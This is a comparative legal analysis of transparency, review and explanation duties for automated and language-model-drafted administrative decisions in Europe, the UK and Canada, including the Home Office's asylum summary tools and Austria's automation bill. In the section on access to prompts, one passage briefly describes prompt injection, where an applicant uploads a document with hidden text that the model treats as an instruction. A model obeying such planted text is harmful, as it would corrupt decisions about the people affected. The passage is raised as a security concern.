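German law mainly restricts which decisions an authority may automate. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority can issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This test works well for a tax formula but is less decisive for a vague legal term such as "fault". German courts normally review the meaning and application of such terms in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment that would rule out automation. For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Neither section gives the person affected a right to know the program's rules, but the person can contest a decision that an authority automated unlawfully.

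Spain's highest court considered the question in a freedom of information case about BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Suppliers enter an applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag without giving reasons. The suppliers must follow the flag. Civio, a transparency foundation, asked for the technical specification, the test results and the source code, and by early 2019 it had won access to everything except the code. The ministry argued that publishing the code would infringe the state's copyright and help attackers reach tax and social security records.

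The lower courts agreed with the ministry. One accepted that BOSCO was only a tool within a procedure and that judges could still review the final decision. The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), deriving a principle of algorithmic transparency from the constitutional right of access to public records. It held that copyright protected the code, but that courts had to weigh this protection against the public interest in checking whether the program followed the law. Security risks were also relevant, though the judges observed that designers can usually foresee and reduce them.

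Anyone can make such a request, without giving a reason or having received a decision. UNEF sought much the same thing from French universities and lost. The Tribunal Supremo described an algorithm as a chain of pre-established instructions, and source code as the translation of those instructions into a programming language. That description fits BOSCO but not a language model, so Ms B. could obtain all the code that runs a language model and still not know how it had treated her resignation.

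In the United Kingdom, public bodies record their algorithmic tools in a published register under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record describes how a tool works, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to complete records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. Journalists and researchers can use the register to find out that a tool exists. The register gives individuals no rights, and an applicant cannot have a refusal set aside because a record is missing. Rights to information about automated decisions come from data protection law.

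| System | Trigger | What the person receives | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied | Complaint, lawsuit, compensation |
| AI Act, article 86 | Decision based on output of a listed high-risk system | Role of the system, main elements of the decision | Complaint, national penalties |
| Italy | Public use of an algorithm or AI | A comprehensible account of how it works | Annulment possible |
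| Canada | System assists or replaces human judgment | Role, data, criteria, output, main factors | Internal measures, support for judicial review |
| Germany | Full automation | No separate right to the rules | Challenge to the decision |
| Spain | Request by anyone | Potentially the source code | Court order to disclose |
| United Kingdom | Tool with significant influence or public contact | A public record, nothing individual | No individual remedy |

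### Ms B.'s refusal under arrangement C

In Canada, a federal department would owe Ms B. an explanation because the model that proposed the refusal assisted the official who signed it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act should also cover her once it binds the agency. The Commission gives recommending outcomes to case handlers as an example of high-risk use, and an official who adopts the proposal decides on the basis of the system's output. Neither rule depends on how long the official spent reviewing the file.

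Under the GDPR, by contrast, Ms B.'s right to an explanation could depend on how the official worked. If the official relied on the proposal heavily enough for SCHUFA to apply, she would have a right to know what the model actually did. If the official read the file and formed an independent view, article 15(1)(h) would guarantee her nothing. An agency that proves careful review thus avoids the GDPR duty, but that proof doesn't release it from article 86. In her case, article 86 would therefore largely fill the gap left by the GDPR, except during the years in which only the GDPR may apply.

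Ms B. might also use the ordinary right of access, which doesn't require an automated decision. In CK's case, the judges treated the profile the company had generated as personal data that CK was entitled to see. By that logic, a draft stating that Ms B. resigned without good reason contains personal data about her. The agency could cite the CJEU's 2014 judgment in *YS and Others*, which held that the facts about the applicant in an immigration official's internal note were personal data, but the legal analysis itself was not. If the agency's argument succeeded, Ms B. would receive her income and the date of her resignation, but perhaps not the passage that applied the word "fault" to them.

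Italy's 2025 law clearly covers a model that supports an official. It is less clear whether the agency could make the model "knowable" in the sense of the 2019 judgments. It could disclose its instructions, the circulars and the documents the model received. It could not easily state what priority the model gave to the resignation over the night shifts, and an Italian judge might regard this as a defect in the refusal. A German court would see no breach of the limits on full automation, since an official signed the refusal. In Spain, BOSCO would be an imperfect precedent, because the Supreme Court was considering a program that produced a result without any official's involvement. In the UK, Ms B. might find a public record that describes the model but contains no information about her.

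The systems would also differ on what counts as a good answer. A printout of the source code might satisfy a Spanish freedom of information request, but it would fail the CJEU's test because Ms B. couldn't understand it. The agency might satisfy the CJEU by rerunning the model and telling her, truthfully, that it would have proposed the grant if she had been dismissed. That would not be enough under the French decree or in Canada, where she should also learn the data, the criteria and the model's original proposal.

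If the agency gave her no usable answer, the Italian case law would give her the best chance of having the refusal annulled for that reason alone. She could prove a breach of article 86 or the Canadian directive and still not get the grant.

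## Who decides when an official signs a machine-written draft

Under arrangement C, a model proposes to refuse Ms B.'s grant and writes the reasons, and an official signs. Some of her rights depend on what the official did before signing. If the official merely approved the text, the refusal is hard to distinguish from a fully automated one. In France, a fully automated refusal is void without a notice and lawful only if the agency has control of the processing. Neither rule applies if the official examined her case.

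According to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to a recent bill, a decision is fully automated if a machine produces its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. It is still fully automated if an official typed in the data at the start or if colleagues inspect a sample of the letters. A draft that a machine wrote by itself can become a human decision only if an official examines its content comprehensively and then confirms it by an act of will.

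A signature shows that the official confirmed the draft, but not that they examined it. An official who reads Ms B.'s file, finds the employer's letter and still concludes that she was at fault has made the decision themselves, even if they don't change a word of the draft. If they read only the draft and sign it because they find it convincing, they have signed a decision made by the model.

### What a real review requires

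An official needs the authority to depart from the draft. Most formally have that authority, but they have a good reason not to use it if they must write to a superior whenever they change a draft and can approve one with a click.

They also need the file. The employer's letter about night shifts is the document most likely to change the outcome of Ms B.'s case, and someone who sees only the draft can't tell that the model left it out.

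An official who has to clear 40 drafts in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each. If a typical file takes 25 minutes to read, that official cannot read every file in full, even if the agency's instructions require it.

The last requirement is competence, meaning that the official has to know the law on fault well enough to notice when a fluent paragraph misapplies it. This may be harder than writing the paragraph, because new recruits discover what they don't know when they have to write the reasons themselves, but not when they read a finished draft.

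### The Home Office's asylum tools

It is unconfirmed whether any French administration uses a language model to propose or draft decisions about individuals. The reported uses of Albert, the French state's own assistant, do not include this. It is also unconfirmed whether Nevada went ahead with its plan to have a language model draft rulings on unemployment appeals.

The fullest record comes from the UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims. It gives caseworkers two tools. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Both use GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. OpenAI released that model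 in 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

All caseworkers who decide claims have had the search tool since July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible.

Both tools belong to arrangement B, because the caseworker still reaches the decision and writes the reasons. In *Asylum*, Norris (2025) told Parliament that the ministry has also been working on an assistant that helps draft the letters announcing the outcome. The minister added that the assistant would not make the decision. It would still bring the ministry closer to arrangement C.

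*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent inspector of the UK's border and immigration services, found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases.

#### The 2024 pilots

The ministry tried out both tools in 2024 and published the results in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). It compared caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who did not:

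| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, later 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Effect on the quality of decisions | None found | None found |

Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. In a survey of 26 users, 77 percent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but 23 percent were not fully confident in the information. The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript a statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple.

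#### Checks on live summaries

Once the tool was in general use, the specialists checked only a few summaries, 203 between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. Of the 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, 30 failed the second review, about 15 percent of the original 203.

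If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the margin of error on the 22 percent is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{203}} \approx 0.057$$

or about 6 percentage points. The true failure rate would then lie between roughly 16 and 28 percent, well above the 9 percent in the pilot. Counting only the summaries that failed twice gives a range of about 10 to 20 percent, so the deterioration is less certain on that measure. The ministry has not explained how it drew the sample.

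The live checks also use different standards from the pilot. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the live checks, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The live checks are therefore probably more lenient about omissions. Caseworkers are also less likely to notice omissions than other errors, since a false statement may at least look odd.

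The frequently quoted figure that specialists checked 0.3 percent of summaries is an estimate. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers, explains that the figure comes from dividing 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases. The ministry hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If it produced one for only half of those cases, the share would still be only 0.6 percent. The minister confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped.

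#### What claimants learn

The ministry tells claimants nothing about either tool. In April 2026, in a second written answer headed *Asylum*, Norris (2026) said that it gave them no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they never see the summary. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) warns that inaccurate information could enter the decision this way.

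Other routes to information have not helped much. By October 2026, the ministry had not entered the tools in the UK's public register of algorithms, and it has said that it is completing its records retrospectively. In June, the Information Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the ministry could withhold the material requested about its pilots.

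#### The ministry's defence

The Home Office argues that a human is involved at every stage. According to Norris, caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If caseworkers do read everything, they should catch a bad summary before it does any harm, and the claimant loses little by not seeing the summary. The tool would then mainly help caseworkers refresh their memory of a long case.

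However, the pilot measured the time saved on the reading itself. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 percent, means that caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and 49 with it. Illingworth's conclusion that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record goes a little too far, because people read faster when they know the outline of a story. But the summary had no references to the transcript, so it could not help caseworkers find a particular passage, and the evaluation doesn't report how much of each transcript they read.

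Working conditions also make careful reading less likely. Tuckett's inspectors surveyed caseworkers in July 2025, before the full rollout of the summary tool. Of the 252 who answered the questions on targets, training and managers, 86 percent disagreed that their targets were at the right level, 84 percent thought senior managers put quantity first, and 60 percent disagreed that their training had equipped them to write refusals. Over just more than a year, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42 percent, typically after about 11 months in the job. In 2023 the ministry had quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers without testing whether they could analyse evidence.

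This evidence shows that two conditions for a real review, time and competence, were already weak before the summary tool arrived. It doesn't prove that caseworkers rely on summaries instead of transcripts. The tool could ease the pressure by saving time, but only if managers don't respond by raising the targets.

### Testing whether officials catch mistakes

People sometimes accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. The ministry looked for this bias by interviewing 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. The interviews can't rule out automation bias, because someone who relies on a summary without noticing would also report no influence.

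The comparison of decision quality is better evidence because it doesn't depend on users' beliefs about themselves. Reviewers found that a similar share of sampled decisions from each group met the standard. But the specialists had already removed the 9 percent of summaries they considered faulty. The pilot therefore shows that caseworkers decided about as well with screened summaries as without any. It could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one. That is what matters for live use, where 22 percent of the sampled summaries failed the first check.

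An agency could test this directly by planting known mistakes. It could take closed cases, remove the employer's letter from some of the summaries, and randomly assign officials to receive either the altered or the unaltered versions. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would measure how far officials follow the summary on that point. The same design works for full drafts, except that the agency would insert a wrong conclusion instead of removing a fact.

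Acceptance rates are a poor substitute. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 reach the wrong outcome:

| | Careful official | Careless official |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Drafts accepted | 955 (95.5 percent) | 995 (99.5 percent) |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 5 | 45 |

The careless official sends out nine times as many wrong decisions as the careful one, although their acceptance rates differ by only four percentage points. As models improve and produce fewer wrong drafts, the two rates will move even closer together. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping, and an agency can't prove careful review by pointing to a handful of changed drafts.

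### Austria's bill and "decisive influence"

The Home Office says a caseworker always decides, but Austria is preparing to issue some decisions without an official's approval. Its general administrative procedure act, the AVG, has required a human to approve every written decision, even those a computer produces in bulk. The government's bill (*Regierungsvorlage*) would add a section 18a lifting this requirement for matters that an authority designates by regulation. The government introduced a first draft in March 2026.

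The National Council, the lower house, passed the bill on 23 September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the three governing parties voted for it and the right-wing FPÖ and the Greens voted against. According to Cornelißen, the news site heise considered the upper house's consent a formality. The new rules take effect at the end of the day on which the official gazette publishes them. Their publication has not been confirmed.

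#### The courts' older test

Austrian courts began dealing with computer-generated decisions decades before language models. In 1980, the Constitutional Court held that such a decision reflected the authority's will if an official approved the printout, or if the authority approved the program and the staff who ran it had no choices to make.

In 1987, the court held that the constitution does not require a signature on a decision, and that the decision need not originate in the mind of a particular person. But the authority named on the decision must actually have initiated it and must be able to have a decisive influence ("bestimmender Einfluss") on the process that produces it. The Administrative Court added in 2006 that a contractor may enter the data and run the program on the authority's behalf.

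Software with fixed rules easily meets this test, because whoever approves the formula behind Mr K.'s tax bill has in effect approved every correct bill in advance. An authority that approves a language model does not know what output the model will produce about Ms B.'s resignation. The Austrian Parliament's notes likewise describe machine learning as a possible "black box", in which factors outside the law may affect the outcome without anyone noticing.

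Section 18a therefore permits a fully automated decision only if technical and organisational measures secure the authority's decisive influence. It requires at least:

- sufficient technical traceability of the system;
- a documented test phase before use;
- the ability to intervene in the process;
- continuing checks that the decisions are lawful.

According to the notes, this means that an authority using machine learning must know enough about the system to make a well-founded forecast of its results. As a rule, the system may not keep changing its own methods while in use, and the authority must approve and test it again after an update. The notes also argue that it must be possible for a learning system to satisfy the traceability requirement, because otherwise authorities could hardly use one. This circular argument shows what the government wanted to permit, but not that anyone can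 trace the results.

Testing lets the authority influence how often a model is right. If the model reaches the same outcome as experienced officials in 98 of 100 test files, the authority has good grounds to expect mostly correct decisions. But it still has not decided the other two files, or Ms B.'s case. Under the 1980 and 1987 rulings, an authority that approved a program had settled each result in advance. It is an open question whether the Constitutional Court would accept influence over accuracy as a substitute for settling each result.

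#### The arguments for and against

The government's main argument is convenience. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, said in APA-OTS's *Verfassungsausschuss beschließt umfassende Verwaltungsreform* (2026) that people lose time on excessive forms and unnecessary waits. His examples of suitable decisions were fee notices and general subsidies. The Austrian Economic Chamber (WKÖ) supports the bill for similar reasons, and its *KI-gestützte Bescheide sind wichtiges Instrument für Bürokratieabbau* (2026) describes simple, standardised mass procedures as the main use.

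The text covers more than these examples. A matter must be suitable for automation given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. But according to the notes, discretion or a vague legal term doesn't rule out automation if the authority can settle typical cases in advance. An Austrian agency could perhaps automate the assessment of a condition like Ms B.'s "fault" by first setting rules for resignations after a change of shifts.

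Before the vote, the digital rights group epicenter.works objected that the bill leaves its scope to regulations. Depending on the matter, a minister, a state government or one of about 2,092 municipalities could decide what to automate, and the law itself does not exclude asylum or social assistance. In *KI darf menschliche Verantwortung in Behördenentscheidungen nicht ersetzen* (2026), the FPÖ's spokesman called the bill too vague, too far-reaching and constitutionally doubtful. The Greens complained in *Regierungsabgeordnete winken KI-Bescheide durch* (2026) that nobody in committee could say which AI systems the authorities would use or who would control them.

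epicenter.works also argues that the four safeguards are ordinary IT management and sidestep the question of decisive influence. This is persuasive for language models, although the group overstates the older test when it describes it as requiring a human official to keep that influence. The 1987 ruling requires it of the authority.

The group's complaint about time limits is weaker. A person has two weeks to object to an automated decision, while the authority can revoke or change it for two months. But the person doesn't have to find a mistake in that time, because an objection ends the decision whether or not it was lawful. Section 18a does not apply to the new decision, so a human must approve it. Ms B. would have nothing to lose by objecting to a refusal. Someone who received part of what they asked for might hesitate, because an objection would end that decision too. Others will accept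 a refusal because it reads convincingly.

Every automated decision must also state that it is fully automated, and the authority must announce online which matters it handles this way. The notes also mention a plain-language summary, but the bill's text does not require one.

The remedy requires an official to approve the new decision personally, but the bill does not prevent that official from starting with another machine-written draft. If the official signs the draft without reading the file, the person who objected to arrangement D gets another decision made in the same way, but labelled as arrangement C.

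### When B and C amount to D

Arrangement C amounts to D when the official contributes only a signature, which is usually the case if any one of the four conditions is missing. For example, an official may have the file and plenty of time but no real power to refuse the draft, or may have that power but never open the file.

The review also has to cover the point that decides the case. Suppose the official checks Ms B.'s income against her payslips, confirms that it is 1,350 euros, and signs. A human has then made the finding on income. However, the agency refused the grant because of fault, and no human considered whether the night shifts excused the resignation. On that point the decision is fully automated in substance. But an official who reads the employer's letter, thinks about it and agrees with the draft has decided the case, even if they did not check the spelling of her name or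 the list of statutes.

For C to remain a human decision, the official must be able to say what in the file supports the contested finding and what would have led them to reject it. They don't have to redo all the work. If they did, drafts would save no time, and no head of department could decide anything based on a subordinate's work.

Arrangement B is less likely to become D, because the model doesn't propose an outcome. An official who reads only the summary still has to judge whether Ms B. was at fault, so the decision is human even though a machine selected the facts. B turns into D when the summary leaves nothing to judge. If the agency's circular treats every resignation without a stated reason as fault, and the summary reads "resigned, no reason given", the official who refuses the grant is only carrying out the result. The Home Office's tool is further from D than this example,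 since an interview summary rarely settles whether a claimant is credible or in danger, and it stays further from D if caseworkers read every transcript, as the ministry requires.

If a court accepted this analysis, it would apply article 47 of the Data Protection Act to Ms B.'s signed refusal, and the agency could no longer avoid nullity for a missing notice by having an official sign the decision. Ms B. would again have trouble proving her case, because only the agency knows how long the official had the file open and which documents they looked at.

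In Austria, an applicant whose refusal was signed unread could argue that the official never gave the approval the AVG requires, so no valid decision exists. If that argument failed, she would be worse off than someone whose refusal was openly automated. That person would learn that no official had considered the case, and could get a human decision just by objecting within two weeks.

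## Rules and control when the algorithm is a language model

In France, if a language model agent refused Ms B.'s grant on its own, the refusal would have to meet conditions that date from 2018. The same conditions would apply to a refusal signed by an official if a court found that the official had contributed only the signature. A group of senators had challenged the bill that adapted French data protection law to the GDPR, including its provision on administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld that provision in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) and spelled out the limits on its use.

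### Decision 2018-765 DC

Several of the senators' objections apply directly to language models. The senators argued that an administration that decides solely by algorithm gives up its power to assess individual situations. They also argued that a "self-learning" algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so the administration no longer knows which rules produced a decision, and nobody can publish them in advance.

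The judges answered that the provision only lets an authority use an algorithm to assess someone's situation according to rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. The authority still needs a legal basis for each decision and must apply the law in force. The judges then listed three conditions:

1. The decision carries the explicit notice, and the person can obtain the main characteristics of the algorithm on request.
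2. The person can appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
3. The algorithm does not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions or trade union membership.

Because of the first condition, an agency cannot let an agent decide alone while keeping the agent's workings secret under point 2 of article L. 311-5 of the Code.

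The third condition could rule out using an agent before its rules are even considered. A calculator reads only the fields its designers chose, whereas an agent that opens every document in a housing file will eventually process a medical certificate or a letter that mentions sick leave. The agency could filter out such documents first, but the filter, which might well be another language model, would have to read them.

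Under the duty of control, the authority must be able to give the person a detailed and intelligible explanation. The judges concluded that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

### An amendment aimed at deep learning

The bill already required control of the processing, but deputies added the duty to explain by an amendment in January 2018. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) states that its purpose was to stop authorities from taking automatic decisions with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, "such as deep learning algorithms". Language models are built with deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers, so the deputy who wrote the duty thought that it ruled out the technology behind them.

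The text that became article 47 does not name any technique, so an authority that could explain a deep learning system in detail would comply with it, regardless of what Forteza expected.

*Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), a Conseil d'État study for the Prime Minister, describes the scope of the judges' ban as uncertain. The government had told the judges that the bill allowed only algorithms that carry out operations programmed by their designer. That limit would exclude every system that learns from data, even a very simple one. The official commentary on the decision also rules out "self-learning" algorithms, but the judges used that term only when reporting the senators' argument.

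The Conseil d'État criticised both possible readings of the ban. Banning every system that learns makes little sense, because a large program with hand-written rules can be harder to explain than a simple trained model. Banning only models that keep learning while in use would leave authorities with models that stay fixed after training, which the Conseil considers less accurate in principle.

The first criticism is convincing, since CNAF's risk score for benefit claimants is a statistical model whose published coefficients are easy to read. The second is less convincing for language models, whose weights normally stay fixed in use. Developers release improvements as new versions, which an agency can test before using them on anyone's case. The narrower reading also fits the judges' wording better, since they banned algorithms that revise their rules without the authority's validation, not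 all trained algorithms.

### Does a language model revise its own rules?

On the narrower reading, the answer depends on which part of the system changes and whether anyone at the agency approves the change.

As long as the agency runs one version of a model, the weights do not change, because the model does not learn from the files it handles.

The ban on self-revision doesn't cover a supplier's update, because the supplier, not the algorithm, replaces the weights. The wider duty of control does cover it, because that duty extends to changes in the processing. If the supplier switches to a new version and the agency finds out a month later, the agency did not control that change, even if the new version is better.

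Fine-tuning (further training on the agency's own examples) should be acceptable if staff choose the examples and test the result before using it. It becomes self-revision if the software retrains the model every night on the latest decisions and puts it into service without anyone's approval. Under arrangement C, most of those decisions would be drafts that the model wrote and an official signed. If the model had a slight tendency to blame people who resign, that tendency would then appear in the next night's training examples as if officials had confirmed it.

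Retrieval can have a similar effect while the weights stay the same. If the ministry issues a new circular on fault and staff add it to the database, people have changed the rules. An agency may also want the model to find earlier decisions. The CADA has been testing a comparable tool since April 2025. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the tool searches the commission's past opinions for those most relevant to informal questions from authorities. It doesn't decide anyone's case. But if Ms B.'s agency let an agent search earlier refusals and add its own, a refusal the agent wrote one day could serve as a precedent against her the next, even though no official had approved the rule.

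The clearest example of self-revision is an agent's memory, the notes that some agents save for later sessions. After a difficult file, an agent might record that a resignation counts as fault unless the applicant supplies a medical certificate. If the software puts this note in the prompt for Ms B.'s case, the algorithm has written a new rule and applied it to her. To base decisions on such an agent alone, the agency would have to approve each note before it is used or switch the memory off.

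Models also adapt within a single conversation. A model given three sample decisions in the prompt tends to imitate them. An agent that concludes in its fourth step that Ms B. had no good reason to resign will probably build on that conclusion in its ninth. But the effect ends with the conversation, so it can hardly be called a revision of the rules. The exception is when an agency processes several files in one conversation to save money, because the model's treatment of the first applicant can then influence its treatment of the fifth.

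A system with fixed weights, an approved database and no memory would thus comply with the ban on self-revision, but it would less easily meet the requirement that the authority define the rules and criteria in advance. Ms B.'s agency has defined a criterion, fault, and left the model to determine what it covers. The agency never made a rule on night shifts, so there is none for the model to revise when it applies the criterion to them.

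### The four items for Ms B.

Under arrangement C, where the model proposes the outcome and an official signs, the duty of control does not apply if the official really decides. Rules disclosure still does, provided that a draft counts as a partial basis for the decision. Suppose that Ms B. asks for the rules and the agency has kept complete records. Its reply on the four items in the decree might look like this:

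| Item in the decree | What Ms B. receives |
|---|---|
| Degree and manner of contribution | The model proposed the refusal and wrote the reasons. An official read the file, changed one sentence and signed. |
| Data and sources | Income of 1,350 euros, from the income register. Three months of arrears, from the landlord's statement. Resignation and move to night shifts, from the employer's letter. |
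| Parameters and weighting | Income limit of 1,400 euros: met. Arrears not the applicant's own fault: not met. Weight given to the night shifts: unknown. |
| Operations | The software assembled the prompt, retrieved two circulars and generated one draft. The official edited it. |

The first row is useful even without a percentage, because Ms B. learns from it that the finding of fault first appeared in the draft. For the second row, the agency has to list what the model received. If the software shortened a long file and dropped the employer's letter, a list of everything in the file would be false. "Data processed" more naturally means the information used in her case than the texts on which the supplier trained the model, because the decree concerns a decision about one person. The agency could not list the training texts anyway.

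The third row is the most difficult. Engineers call a model's weights its parameters, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Printed at 5,000 numbers a page, they would fill 35 million pages. They would also be the same for every applicant, whereas the decree requires the parameters as applied to the person concerned. Here, "parameters" must therefore mean the criteria that counted in Ms B.'s case, and "weighting" must mean how much each one counted.

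The agency could ask the model how much weight it had given the night shifts. The model might output "about 30 percent", but that would be newly generated text, not a stored coefficient. The agency could also point out that the decree requires weighting only where relevant. That point holds for Mr K.'s tax bill, which involved no weighing, but not for Ms B.'s case, where the dispute is about whether the night shifts outweigh her resignation.

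The fourth row is accurate but leaves out the step that matters to her. More detail wouldn't help. A model of this kind performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so with 175 billion parameters, a letter of 600 tokens requires about

$$2 \times 175 \times 10^{9} \times 600 = 2.1 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, or 210 trillion, not counting those needed to read the prompt. Mr K. received three lines of arithmetic that were both complete and readable. For Ms B., the agency can offer a readable outline or a complete calculation, and neither shows how a resignation became fault.

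The Conseil d'État would require less. In its study, it says that giving the exact contribution of every parameter is probably unnecessary and perhaps counterproductive. The minimum is to identify the key variables behind a result, much as an official can name the two or three criteria that seemed decisive. By that standard, the third row might be adequate if the agency could establish that the resignation was decisive, for example by a counterfactual test.

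However, the study goes too far when it suggests that an explanation should aim more to satisfy the person than to meet an objective standard. A language model can produce a satisfying explanation for almost any outcome. If Ms B.'s satisfaction were the test, the agency could pass it with a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with how the model reached its proposal.

### Looking for the rules

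Article L. 311-3-1 entitles Ms B. to the "rules defining the processing". Five parts of the system could count as those rules:

| Candidate | Can the agency disclose it? | Is it intelligible? | Does it fix the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only if it holds them and has the right to share them | No | Only together with the prompt and the settings |
| System prompt | Probably | Yes | Rarely, on a question such as fault |
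| Internal guidance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrieved texts | Yes, without other people's data | Mostly | Only if one of them settles the point |
| Model version | Yes | Only as a name | No |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the software places before each file. It is the most promising candidate because somebody at the agency wrote it in ordinary language and it applies to everyone. But an instruction to "assess whether the arrears are the applicant's own fault" only repeats the legal condition, so reading it would not tell Ms B. how the model answers that question.

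Internal guidance has even less influence on the outcome. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), from the state's digital directorate, sets out five basic principles for officials who use generative AI. Such general principles may affect how carefully an official checks a draft, but they do not determine whether night shifts excuse a resignation.

If a retrieved circular deals with resignations after a change of working hours, it can determine the outcome, and Ms B. can read it and argue that it is wrong or that the model misapplied it. If the circulars don't mention the subject, the model settles the point without them. Ms B. can't learn how it did so from the name of the model version, although an expert could use the name to rerun her case while that version remains available.

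#### Access to prompts

It is unconfirmed whether the CADA or a French court has ruled on access to a prompt. In its report for 2024, the CADA described its doctrine on source code and algorithms as clear. It had so far received few requests about AI but expected new questions soon.

According to the Conseil d'État study, the general rules let the public request the files, the source code and all the finished documentation of an AI system used for a public service. An authority can refuse to release preparatory documents, but that exception should end once the system is in use. The authority only has to hand over documents that already exist, so Ms B. could not use this right to make the agency write down rules that the model never had.

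A prompt also resembles the internal guidelines that tell officials how to assess files. Guglielmi (2023), in *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français*, discusses a proposal to treat algorithms as such guidelines, and finds that it works better for the officials who use them than for members of the public. The comparison is strained for a tax calculator but much closer for a prompt that instructs a model to treat a resignation as fault unless the applicant proves a serious reason, because the same instruction sent to staff would be a guideline.

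The agency could rely on two tax rulings that Guglielmi cites, one from the Conseil d'État in 2018 and one from the Paris administrative court of appeal in 2021. Under these rulings, a tax office that proposes a reassessment must specify the files it used, the nature of the processing and how it determined the figures, but does not have to disclose its algorithms or software. The rulings concern the content of a reassessment proposal, so they do not establish that an agency can refuse a request under article L. 311-3-1 for the rules.

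The security of information systems is a better reason to refuse disclosure. An applicant who knows the exact wording of a prompt may find it easier to upload a document containing hidden text that the model will take for an instruction. This risk could justify withholding some technical passages, but hardly the sentence that defines fault for the model. Under arrangement D, an agency that withheld the agent's operating principles for security reasons could not let the agent decide alone.

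#### Supplier secrecy

French authorities already buy some of their algorithms. Lanna reports that four companies supplied the video surveillance software for the 2024 Paris Olympics. With a language model, the supplier's rights matter mainly for the weights. The Conseil d'État study explains that standard French terms for public IT contracts distinguish what a supplier develops for the authority from what it already had. A general-purpose model normally counts as something the supplier already had, while a prompt the supplier writes for the authority counts as developed for it.

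Under the Code, an authority may release documents covered by a third party's intellectual property only with the owner's consent, so Ms B. will probably not get the weights of a commercial model. Suppliers may also invoke business secrecy, but the study expects this to succeed only rarely because of the constitutional right of access. In December 2021, the EU's General Court also rejected that argument for some documents about iBorderCtrl, a system meant to help detect false statements at the EU's borders.

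The agency may not have the whole prompt either. Some suppliers add their own instructions before the agency's, and the agency can't disclose instructions it has never seen.

If a contract leaves the agency unable to explain in detail how the agent treated Ms B., the agency fails its duty of control, whatever the reason for the supplier's secrecy. An agency might argue that it can withhold the supplier's material and still let an agent decide alone, because point 2 of L. 311-5 does not mention business secrecy by name. But the judges made no exception for secrets when they explained the duty of control.

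An agency could avoid these difficulties by using an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers. It could then keep the same version as long as it liked and publish the weights, subject to the licence. But Ms B. could not tell from the weights why her resignation counted as fault.

### Can a language model be the sole basis?

The case against letting a language model decide alone rests on three premises:

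1. An authority may base a decision solely on an algorithm only if it can communicate the rules that determined the outcome.
2. The weights of a language model are not intelligible rules.
3. Nothing else in the system determines the outcome.

If all three are true, arrangement D is unlawful however accurate the agent is.

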